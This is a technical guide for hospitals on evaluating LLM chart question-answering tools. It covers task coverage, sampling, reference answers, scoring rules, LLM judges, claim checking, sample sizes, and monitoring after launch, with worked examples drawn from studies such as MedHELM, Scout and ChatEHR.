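To check whether its questions cover the work that staff do, a hospital needs a list of that work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Twenty-nine clinicians in 14 specialties checked an initial list of 98 tasks, taken from an earlier research review. They rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The revised list has 121 tasks in 22 groups, under five headings: clinical decision support, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration.

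The tests don't cover the whole list. The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks. Each of the 22 groups has at least one, but 15 have only one, so a good score for a group may come from a single task within it. EHRSQL, one of the 37, was among the benchmarks on which models did worst.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 0.76 to 0.89 on communication with patients and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap, because a panel of language models graded free-text answers while many other tasks required an exact match.

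A hospital can map its own log in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of a few hundred queries and remove anything that identifies a patient.
2. Have two clinicians match each query to a task separately, by what the user wanted to do. "Is creatinine rising?" and "plot creatinine" belong together. They should be free to choose "no match".
3. Group the queries with no match and write new tasks for them.
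4. Count the queries for each task, and note which tasks have a benchmark that uses patient records.

| Query | Closest MedHELM task |
|---|---|
| creat since vanc? | Track lab trends |
| new abx ok with warfarin? | Check drug interactions |
| what did the other hospital find | Synthesize external and internal records |
| has he signed consent | No obvious match |

The fourth step can leave large gaps. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) could match only 10 of the 20 most common tasks in Stanford's ChatEHR log to MedHELM, even though many of the people who built MedHELM work at Stanford. A language model can sort the rest of a long log, but clinicians should check a sample of its labels.

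### A sampling plan

A tool's question log contains only what people thought was worth asking. Users stop asking questions that the tool gets wrong, and a hospital that hasn't bought a tool yet has no log. In that case, staff can spend a week writing down everything they look up in charts, in the words they would type, and nobody should tell them which questions to avoid.

1. **Spread the questions over departments and roles.** Start from each department's share of the log, then set a minimum for small ones, so that surgery doesn't end up with 12 questions out of 1,314. Include nurses, pharmacists and coding staff as well as doctors. Limit each person to about 5% of the total.
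2. **Keep the original wording.** Leave in abbreviations and typing errors. Record which chart was open and what the user had just asked, because "and yesterday?" means nothing without them.
3. **Label each question by kind and answerability.** Two people should decide whether it is clear, vague or unanswerable from the data the tool can reach. If there are too few unanswerable ones, take a clear question such as "when did she start vancomycin?" and ask it about a patient who never had the drug.
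4. **Add rare questions where an error could do harm.** Pharmacists and incident reports are good sources. Examples are a penicillin allergy that appears only in an old letter, or the last dose of a blood thinner before surgery.
5. **Weight the results back to normal use.** The test will contain far more dangerous and unanswerable questions than the log, so its raw score will not represent an ordinary day.

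For a test of 200 questions, the plan might look like this. The log shares and results are invented, and a question that fits several groups goes in the lowest one in the table:

| Group | Share of log | Questions in test | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lookups and trends | 55% | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Summaries and "what has changed?" | 30% | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| Vague | 10% | 30 | 18 (60%) |
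| Unanswerable | 4% | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Rare and dangerous | 1% | 30 | 24 (80%) |

The raw score is 160 out of 200, or 80%. To estimate accuracy in normal use, multiply each group's accuracy by its share of the log and add the results:

0.55 × 90 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 80 = 84.6%

The dangerous questions contribute less than one point to that figure. Even if the tool had answered all 30 wrong, the estimate would be 83.8%, so the hospital should set a separate minimum score for that group.

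## Setting reference answers, scoring and sample size

The 84.6% in the sampling plan depends on someone deciding the right answer to each question, and on a rule for comparing the tool's answers with it. A different sample of 200 questions from the same log would give a somewhat different figure.

### Writing reference answers from local charts

A hospital could copy most of the protocol that Moll and colleagues used in Munich. Before anyone ran the agent, a senior haematologist trained four oncologists on the question types, the answer formats and when to abstain. For each patient, two of the four then answered the questions without seeing each other's answers or anything a model had written. They ignored entries after a cutoff date and followed the most recent document when two conflicted. They used an online form with set fields for dates, doses and yes-or-no answers, and a box to tick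 if the record didn't clearly support an answer.

When the two oncologists disagreed, the haematologist saw both answers side by side and could pick one or write a third. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer against the chart.

The oncologists agreed at once on 326 of the 500 questions, and the haematologist settled another 143. The team dropped the remaining 31, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained. A hospital should keep such questions and mark them as unanswerable.

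Most of the disagreements were harmless. In 39% of the settled cases the two answers meant the same thing, and in 36% one was wrong in a way that would not affect treatment. But agreement fell as the questions got harder. When both oncologists answered, they gave the same answer to 83% of Level 1 questions, 75% of Level 2 questions and 61% of Level 3 questions.

This makes the agent's 65.1% at Level 3 hard to interpret. An oncologist would probably match the final reference more often than they match one colleague, so the human score on these questions would be higher than 61%. To measure the human score, a hospital can have a third clinician answer a sample of the questions, then mark those answers by the same rule it uses for the tool's.

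Papers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the Level 1 questions about MIMIC-IV patients, the annotators agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of the answers were "no", so the annotators would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance. Testers should record both percent agreement and kappa.

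Reference answers can be wrong even after disagreements about them are settled. In Munich, 50 of the agent's answers differed from the reference but were right or defensible, and counting them as correct would raise its share of full matches in the graded run from 75% to 86%. Nobody rechecked the answers that matched, so any mistake shared by the agent and the reference would have gone undetected. One haematologist drafted the questions, settled the disagreements and graded the errors. A hospital should divide those jobs among several people.

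Reference answers in public text-to-SQL benchmarks can be unreliable. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the examples in one popular general benchmark and 62.8% in another, counting ambiguous questions as faults. When they corrected a sample of 100 examples and rescored 16 systems, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Their AI reviewer, which checks reference answers by running small queries on the database, had flagged many of the faults, and experts upheld 83% of its flags on the first benchmark. A hospital could use a similar reviewer to choose which reference answers an analyst should recheck.

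### How each scoring rule goes wrong

| Rule | A right answer it can fail | A wrong answer it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "1.9 mg/dL" when the reference is "1.9" | One that repeats a mistake in the reference |
| Execution accuracy | A query that also returns the date of each result | A query that forgets to exclude urine creatinine, run on a patient with no urine results |
| LLM judge | A correct answer that the reference words differently | A fluent answer that leaves out a warning |
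| Claim-by-claim check | A true claim whose source the checker didn't find | An answer that omits the baseline |

Exact match works for dates, codes and single numbers but is a poor rule for scoring SQL. *Query Carefully* (2025) defines it as a comparison of the text of two queries that ignores only capitalization and extra spaces, so two queries that list the same conditions in a different order would not match.

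Execution accuracy avoids that problem by comparing results, but a faulty query can return the right result by luck. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query with a missing condition, which passes if every record in the test data happens to meet that condition. Testers can catch many of these faulty queries by running each query on several patients, including one whose record contains similar values that the query should exclude.

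Scoring also commonly marks adequate answers as wrong. *SQLMorph* (2026) points out that execution accuracy treats a harmless extra column like a real error, and proposes scoring each cell of the result instead. If the reference has ten creatinine values and the tool returns those ten plus their dates, only 50% of the returned cells were expected, but the tool found 100% of the expected cells, so the tester can see that nothing is missing.

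Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how often such mistakes happen. Two SQL experts judged answers to questions from a general benchmark without seeing the automatic grades. Execution accuracy on the benchmark's own database matched the experts' judgments on only 74–80% of answers, and so did a stricter version that ran each query on several artificial databases. The experts judged 15–18% of the answers that passed the stricter test to be wrong, and only 36–37% of those that failed it. An analyst should therefore review the failures before a hospital counts them against a vendor.

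### LLM judges compared with clinicians

An LLM can grade free-text answers, and Lee and colleagues used one to grade answers to the Korean hospital's questions. LLM judges can agree closely with people when the checklist is specific. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 checklist items, though one model wrote all the answers.

Judges tend to agree less with clinicians on the points that matter most to a hospital. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants for patients, a panel of judges came within one point of clinicians on 79–93% of ratings, with the lowest agreement on clinical safety. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to patients who press for unnecessary care. Its judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the chatbots gave in (kappa of at least 0.936), but they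 never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the physicians gave to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

The choice of clinician can change the result too. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) passed more answers than the stricter of two clinicians, although the sample had only 50 items. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and a vendor could quote either number.

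*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The judge should also come from a different developer than the tool, because earlier work summarized in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that judges can favour their own output. Judges were also found to favour longer answers in some cases.

A hospital can still use an imperfect judge if clinicians grade a random sample of the same answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways to combine the two sets of grades. The simplest subtracts the judge's average error:

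corrected score = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate − clinicians' pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge passes 90 and clinicians pass 82. The judge's pass rate on those 100 is 8 percentage points higher than the clinicians', so the corrected score for the 1,000 answers is 88 − 8 = 80%.

The correction removes the bias, but a mediocre judge adds little precision. If the judge and the clinicians disagree on 12 of the 100 answers, the margin of error is about 7 points, hardly better than the 7.5 points from the clinicians' 100 grades alone. If they disagree on only 4, the margin falls to about 4 points.

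Clinicians' grading also needs planning. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, had seven physicians rate AI summaries of patients' notes on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. The physicians first discussed three model cases and practised on three more. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.867, where 1 is perfect, but one physician's scores alone would be less reliable. The team had also made some summaries bad on purpose, which makes agreement easier. Each rating took about 10 minutes, so two clinicians who each graded the same 200 answers at that pace would need about 67 hours in total.

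### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, so several methods split it into single claims and check each one. FActScore is the share of claims that a trusted source supports. Shah and colleagues used this approach at Stanford with the patient's record as the source. They call a claim a hallucination if it isn't in the record and an inaccuracy if it contradicts the record.

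For the transferred patient whose first vancomycin dose was on Sunday, a tool might answer "Creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.9 after the first vancomycin dose on Monday". The record supports two of the three claims in this answer, the baseline and the latest value, but not the day of the first dose, so the score is 67%. The answer "The latest creatinine is 1.9" would score 100%, although it doesn't tell the doctor whether creatinine rose.

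Testers therefore need a second score for omissions. They can list the facts a full answer must contain and count how many appear. If the list is the baseline, the latest value and the day of the first dose, the short answer contains one of the three.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the first kind of check:

1. A language model splits the text into claims and splits the patient's notes into facts.
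2. For each claim, a search retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best setup.
3. A language model decides whether those facts support the claim, don't support it or don't address it.

In one example, VeriFact found support for 27 of 30 claims in a summary about a patient with infected bile ducts. One of the other three claims was that the patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nurses' notes, the intubation was for a planned procedure.

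Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries about 100 MIMIC-III patients, with three clinicians labelling every statement. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences, and the team suggests that VeriFact does better than the average clinician. That comparison favours VeriFact, because it was compared with the majority vote of three clinicians, which varies less than the single colleague's opinion with which each clinician was compared.

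Most claims in those summaries were also true, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well VeriFact catches false ones. When at least one clinician marked a claim as not supported, agreement among the three dropped to 34%, about what you would expect if one clinician usually objected and the other two accepted the claim. A hospital should probably have a clinician review every claim such a checker flags and a sample of those it passes.

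The checker also needs access to everything the tool can read. Doctors who wrote the original MIMIC-III summaries knew things that were not in the available notes, and VeriFact's agreement on single claims from those summaries fell to 79%, even with its two negative labels merged into one. If a tool reads transfer letters but the checker can't, the checker would flag true claims from the letters as unsupported and accept a false claim that someone had copied into the notes.

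### Grading errors by severity

The Munich agent's errors were serious far more often than the oncologists' disagreements, so an accuracy score needs a severity grade beside it. Graders can ask what would happen if the doctor acted on the answer without checking it:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could change treatment for the worse | "Creatinine is stable at 1.0", when it has risen to 1.9 |
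| Minor | Wrong, but the decision would be the same | The right creatinine result, with the wrong time of day |
| Defensible | The record supports this answer as well as the reference | Counts a tablet that combines clopidogrel with aspirin, when no local rule covers it |

Three grading categories are probably enough. When a second oncologist regraded 46 of the Munich answers without seeing the first grades, kappa was 0.67 for the study's six categories and 0.80 after the team merged them into three. The Munich haematologist was not formally blinded when grading the agent's errors. A hospital can reduce bias from unblinded grading by mixing some clinicians' answers in with the tool's and hiding the source of each one.

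### Reweighting to a different mix of questions

The Munich agent's overall score is an average of its scores on easy, medium and hard questions, weighted by the number of each:

(200 × 86.1 + 179 × 79.5 + 90 × 65.1) / 469 = 79.6%

A clinic with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% would expect

0.20 × 86.1 + 0.30 × 79.5 + 0.50 × 65.1 = 73.6%

The new estimate is also less certain, because half of it comes from the 90 hard questions. Its margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the original score.

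Reweighting works when only the mix of questions differs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents with 500 tasks from 12 software projects. The agents and the pool of tasks stayed the same, but samples that drew equally on every eligible project gave scores 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of that error.

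It fails when the tool's accuracy within a group changes, as FastOMOP's did on single-drug questions in Lancashire. It also can't help with question types the original test left out. Labels such as "hard" can also mislead, since a hard question about myeloma treatment may have little in common with a hard question in surgery.

### How many questions are enough

For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

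1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 55% on 47 questions, as on the Korean hospital's set, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 47) = 0.14, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 69%. Repeating the same 47 questions would average out the tool's variation between runs, but it would not make up for having so few questions.

The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If a tool makes no serious errors in 100 answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the tool could never make one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. Standard statistics software can calculate both. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

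For a run without any errors, there is a simpler calculation. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out, which is roughly 3/n:

| Answers, none with a serious error | Rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The sampling plan included 30 rare and dangerous questions. A tool that makes serious errors 7% of the time, as the Munich agent did, has about an 11% chance of making none in 30 questions. The invented result of 24 right out of 30 is also imprecise, with a Wilson interval from 63% to 90%. A hospital that wants to enforce a minimum score on rare and dangerous questions needs more than 30 of them.

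Comparing two tools takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose tool A gets 160 of 200 right and tool B gets 150. If they had answered different questions, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If they answered the same questions, and only A was right on 20 and only B on 10, the margin is about 5 points, which is still too wide to be confident that A is better.

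### Several questions about one patient

Questions about the same patient are not fully independent. If a chart is disorganized or has a missing letter, a tool may get several of them wrong for the same reason. The standard correction uses the number of questions per patient, m, and the correlation between their results, ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500 questions, five per patient, and a within-patient correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 500 / 1.4, or about 357. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 278.

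Moll and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole patients when they compared methods. But they resampled single questions to calculate the range for each method, such as 76.4–82.8% for the agent, so those ranges are probably a little too narrow.

Repeated wording is a much bigger problem. Qiu tested a small model on school mathematics problems and found a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same problem with different names and numbers. By the formula, 100 problems made from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. A hospital that asks about clopidogrel under five names learns whether the tool knows the synonyms, but it should count the five as one question in its overall score.

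A pilot can estimate the correlation between results for questions about the same patient. The tester asks several questions about each of a few dozen patients and calculates the share of the variation in results that lies between patients. For coding agents, Qiu found that results from 10 earlier systems predicted the extra uncertainty for a typical new system to within 3% in most setups. Small pilots give unstable estimates, so it is sensible to plan for a somewhat higher correlation than the one measured. Asking one question about each of 200 patients avoids this correlation, but clinicians then have to read 200 charts.

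### Predicting local accuracy from public scores and a small sample

Public benchmark scores can predict other public benchmark scores fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a new model's known scores to predict its results on other benchmarks. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The method relies on other models' results for each benchmark, so a hospital could use it for its own test only after running several models on that test.

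Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested something closer to what a hospital needs. They estimated how often a model would agree with one institution's X-ray labels, using results from two other institutions plus 25 to 200 local labels. One of their two best methods treats the outside results as a small number of extra local questions. Applied to chart questions, it would work like this:

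1. **Group the questions and collect the outside scores.** On MIMIC-IV, FastOMOP scored 80.0%, 76.7%, 94.7% and 58.9% on questions about one drug, one condition, two conditions and two drugs. Weighted by the number of questions, the mean μ is 0.779 and the variance v is 0.0144.
2. **Decide how much the outside scores count.** The formula is κ = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1, which gives about 11 here. The more the groups differ from one another, the smaller κ becomes.
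3. **Grade a random local sample.** Count the right answers, y, among the n questions in each group.
4. **Combine the two.** The estimate for a group is (y + κμ) / (n + κ).

If a hospital tests no questions of its own, the estimated accuracy for single-drug questions is 77.9%. If it tested five and the tool got two right, the estimate would fall to 66%. With Lancashire's result of 15 right out of 30, the estimate would be 57%, fairly close to the 50% measured there. The hospital can then weight the estimates for each question group by its own mix of questions.

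In the X-ray study, the estimates from this method were off by about 5 points on average, compared with 11 for a single average across all institutions. But a simple regression that used only the local labels did almost exactly as well, so the outside results added very little. A procedure that chose among seven methods based on their performance elsewhere did worse than both. The first method's 95% intervals contained the actual result only 87% of the time, and 78% at the institution where the models behaved most differently.

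Yu and colleagues also kept "present" and "absent" answers in separate groups, because combining them can hide missed cases. At a Spanish hospital, one model never reported any of six findings in 21,862 judgments. Each finding was present in fewer than 10% of the X-rays with a label for it, so the model agreed with the labels most of the time while missing every case. The same could happen with the myeloma answers in MIMIC-IV, which are mostly negative.

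An estimate like this applies only to the exact setup the hospital tested. When the team asked the same models its questions about the same X-rays in a different format, accuracy fell by 3 points for one model and 11 for another.

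## Trying the tool with clinicians and monitoring it after launch

A local test set has two limits that adding more questions can't remove. The tester chooses the questions, and nobody treats a patient on the basis of the answers. A hospital can relax these limits gradually, in four stages:

| Stage | Who sees the answers | What it can reveal that a test set can't |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Graders only | Failed connections, missing permissions, documents that never reach the tool |
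| Controlled trial | Clinicians working on set tasks, with and without the tool | Whether people work faster or better with it |
| Limited pilot | A few dozen to a few hundred staff | What staff ask when they choose the questions |
| Launch with monitoring | Everyone eligible | Rare errors, changes over time, and whether staff still check the answers |

### Silent tests

In a silent test, the tool runs on live records and saves its answers, but the staff treating the patient don't see them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this "shadow deployment" and suggests it for high-risk uses because it exposes a tool to real conditions without risk to patients. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends the same step for language models that grade answers.

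A question-answering tool is awkward to test this way because staff have no reason to type in questions if they won't see the answers. Instead, a hospital could have staff write down what they look up in charts, as in the sampling plan, and put each question to the tool around the time it came up. A clinician would grade the saved answers later. The hospital should decide beforehand who acts if a grader sees that the tool found something ward staff had missed, such as an allergy.

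A silent test also checks the tool's live connection to the record system, which the frozen-record test misses because it uses a copy of the record that analysts prepared. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chart assistant at a Brussels university hospital that uses Epic. In the first week of the pilot, the tool sometimes failed to retrieve clinical documents. Later, a physician reported an answer that left out pathology results because the hospital's FHIR system had not indexed them correctly. A silent test might have caught both problems before any physician used the tool.

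### A randomised trial of Scout at Duke

Scout is a chart search tool that Duke University's health system built for its own staff. It searches a patient's record in several steps and links each claim in its answer to the source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested whether clinicians did better work with Scout than without it.

A senior physician in each of seven specialties wrote a realistic task, such as filling in a form for a tumour board, and picked ten patient charts. Twenty clinicians each completed the task for five charts with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. The senior physicians graded the finished forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones were done with Scout.

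| Outcome | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per chart | 37.6% shorter | 31.1% to 43.5% shorter |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | −8.7 | −12.0 to −5.5 |
| Completeness (0–10) | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Accuracy (0–10) | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Relevance (0–10) | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

The average time fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the wait for Scout's answers. The team had decided beforehand to accept a quality loss of up to half a point. All three intervals stay above −0.5, so Scout met this criterion.

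These grades are for the clinician's finished work, so Scout's errors don't count if the clinician corrected them. That makes the trial a better guide to daily use than a test of Scout alone, if clinicians check its answers as carefully on the ward as they did in the trial. The participants knew they were in a study and had instructions to verify their work.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare, dangerous errors. Only 100 forms involved Scout, and even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate could have been as high as 3%. Each specialty had two to six participants, and the physician who graded the forms had also chosen the charts. The tasks were designed to take 5 to 15 minutes, so the time saved on a quick question about creatinine could be much smaller.

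A larger trial under way at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's chart summaries or work as usual for 90 days, according to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*. The trial comes before the health system launches the summaries for everyone, which matters because a full launch would leave no comparison group without the tool.

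### What changes when people write the questions

Participants in the Duke trial worked on set tasks. In a November 2026 study at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, physicians also wrote their own questions. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked 14 physicians to query MIMIC-IV through two interfaces. One answered each question on its own, and the other could ask the user for details.

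The conversational tool asked for clarification after 40 of 161 questions that users wrote themselves (24.8%), but after only 1 of 56 set questions (1.8%). These counts include seven staff from earlier pilots. In 36 of the 42 exchanges, one round of clarification was enough.

The tool most often asked users to clarify which patients to include (36%), followed by how to define a measure (24%) and how to group the results (19%). A ward doctor with one chart open doesn't have to choose a group of patients, so the tool may need to ask less often on wards. The 24.8% counts only the questions the tool asked users to clarify. The checkers in SCARE missed about two-thirds of short, vague questions, so some of the Samsung questions that went straight through may have been vague too.

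The physicians gave the conversational interface 85.9 and the other one 68.2 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Ten of the 14 trusted the conversational interface's results more, and the other four trusted both equally. But the study didn't compare accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

A much larger experiment measured how much accuracy drops when people use a model that does well alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults who were lay people, not clinicians. Each read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

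| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The models, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The models, in conversation with a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| The participants, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred mostly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The second loss occurred because participants often didn't pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were relevant. Participants without a model were better at naming conditions than those with one, and about equally good at deciding what to do.

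The usual tests did not predict this. Bean and colleagues compared the results with the models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it scored below 20%. Simulated users did better than real users, and their results were only weakly related to real users' results. EHR-ChatQA also relies on a simulated user, which is a reason for caution about it.

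The drop would probably be a different size in a hospital, because clinicians know which facts matter, a chart tool can read the record directly, and the three models are from 2024. But a clinician can still draw the wrong conclusion when the tool's answer is right. A hospital can measure this in a pilot by asking some clinicians what they concluded from an answer, then comparing their conclusion with the answer and the chart.

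### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford has published the fullest account of a chart question-answering tool in daily use. The tool, ChatEHR, gives a language model the patient's record and lets staff ask questions about it inside the record system. A pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to about 150. On September 9, 2025, Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), who had to watch a training video before using it. By mid-January 2026, 1,450 clinicians were using it, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

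Shah and colleagues used MedHELM results to help choose the models, but found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat because no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people will ask when they can type anything. They study the chat log instead. For a fixed task, such as screening patients for transfer to another unit, they build a test set with answers that clinicians have approved.

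Even fixed tasks gave very different results within one hospital. In early pilots, reviewers judged two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic to be usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses, so the clinic result would have been a poor guide to the nurses' task.

The team used a model to sort the queries in the chat log into 849 kinds of task. Requests for summaries made up 30.3% of queries, and requests to look something up in the record, such as recent chemotherapy, made up 27.6%. These shares are approximate, because two clinicians agreed with the model's labels on only 73.5% of a sample of 100 queries. About 75% of sessions had only one question and answer.

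More than half of the sessions also drew on records from other hospitals, which none of the public tests compared earlier include. When these records became available, users immediately asked for scanned documents too. A tester who relied on public benchmarks would have missed much of what Stanford's staff wanted.

To estimate the error rate, Shah and colleagues checked summaries claim by claim with a language model, once during the pilot and again after launch:

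| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September 9 to December 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Claims not found in the record, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claims that contradict the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims, per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The rate barely changed as the number of users grew, but the errors were unevenly spread. Half of the later summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7 for the overall average to reach 2.33.

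Most of the errors reviewers found in the pilot summaries were of four types: events in the wrong order, mixed-up numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, and misread care plans, such as reading tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. The first two types would directly affect answers to the creatinine question.

Stanford's figure of 2.33 per summary may be too high, because automatic checkers raise false alarms. Gao and colleagues used a similar checker on Scout and then reviewed 187 claims from five outputs by hand. The checker had flagged 17 claims, but the chart supported 11 of them. Of the other six, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and the rest involved outdated information or symptoms in the wrong list. If the same share of Stanford's flags were false, the rate would be about 0.8 per summary, though neither figure counts omissions.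 Five outputs from another tool are too few to correct Stanford's figure, but they are a good reason for any hospital to test its own checker.

### An Epic summary tool in seven hospitals

A 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's inpatient summary tool in a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters. An automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 of the summaries, or about seven facts per summary.

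Yesil Science treats every flagged fact as fabricated, which the evidence doesn't fully support. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms, the true fabrication rate would be closer to 9%. The check covered only five summaries, so it is weak evidence of how the detector performs on unusual ones.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Many notes repeat each other, so a good summary can leave most of them out.

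The 11.79% figure comes from summaries, so it is not an estimate of how often a chart tool answers questions wrongly. A summary contains dozens of facts, many of them unimportant to the reader, while an answer may contain only one. Evaluating summaries also doesn't show whether a tool declines to answer when the record lacks the information.

The finding on consistency is more relevant. When staff regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. New notes may explain some of the changes, but a question-answering tool could also give different answers when choosing among the same notes. A hospital can test this by asking "what has changed since yesterday?" several times within a few minutes.

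### Why user ratings are not enough

Most chart tools have buttons for rating an answer. They are cheap, but few people use them:

| Tool and period | How many ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels pilot, 28 physicians | 5.8% of answers | 53% |
| Brussels after launch, 1,028 users | Under 1% of answers | 47% |
| Scout pilot, 213 users | 4.2% of queries | 62% |
| ChatEHR after launch | From about 5% of users | About two-thirds |

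In Brussels, the number of conversations rose from 482 in the one-month pilot to 14,910 in the five months after launch, but staff left only 190 ratings in the later period. Griot and colleagues think physicians rated conversations more often in the pilot because they were volunteers who knew the team was watching. The researchers doubt that ratings alone are enough to supervise a tool in routine use, and suggest also reviewing a systematic sample of conversations.

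A physician's rating doesn't always show whether an answer was right. One Brussels physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the tool had failed to report the details of an eye operation. Another gave a thumbs-down for a hallucination because the tool had written that palliative care was under consideration. This wasn't in any of the notes, but the physician added that it was true.

Ratings also depend on who leaves them. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a system at an unnamed academic medical centre that closely resembles ChatEHR. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The combined rejection rate was 20%. If each group had rated 25 answers and rejected them at the same rates as before, the combined rate would have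 been 46% for the same tool.

Unell and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which answers users would reject, so that the system could warn them or decline to answer. At its strictest setting, the model flagged 25 of 427 answers, 22 of them correctly, but missed 146 of the 168 that users rejected. At its loosest, it caught 167 of the 168 but flagged 415 answers in total, so many that the warnings would soon lose their effect.

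A monthly random sample of all answers, whether or not users rated them, gives a better estimate of the error rate than user ratings do. Clinicians grade the sample by the same rules as the original test. With 100 graded answers a month, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is about the smallest that would stand out from chance. To detect a smaller fall, the hospital has to grade more answers or combine several months. Thumbs-down answers are worth reviewing separately because they can reveal new kinds of error, though not how common those errors are.

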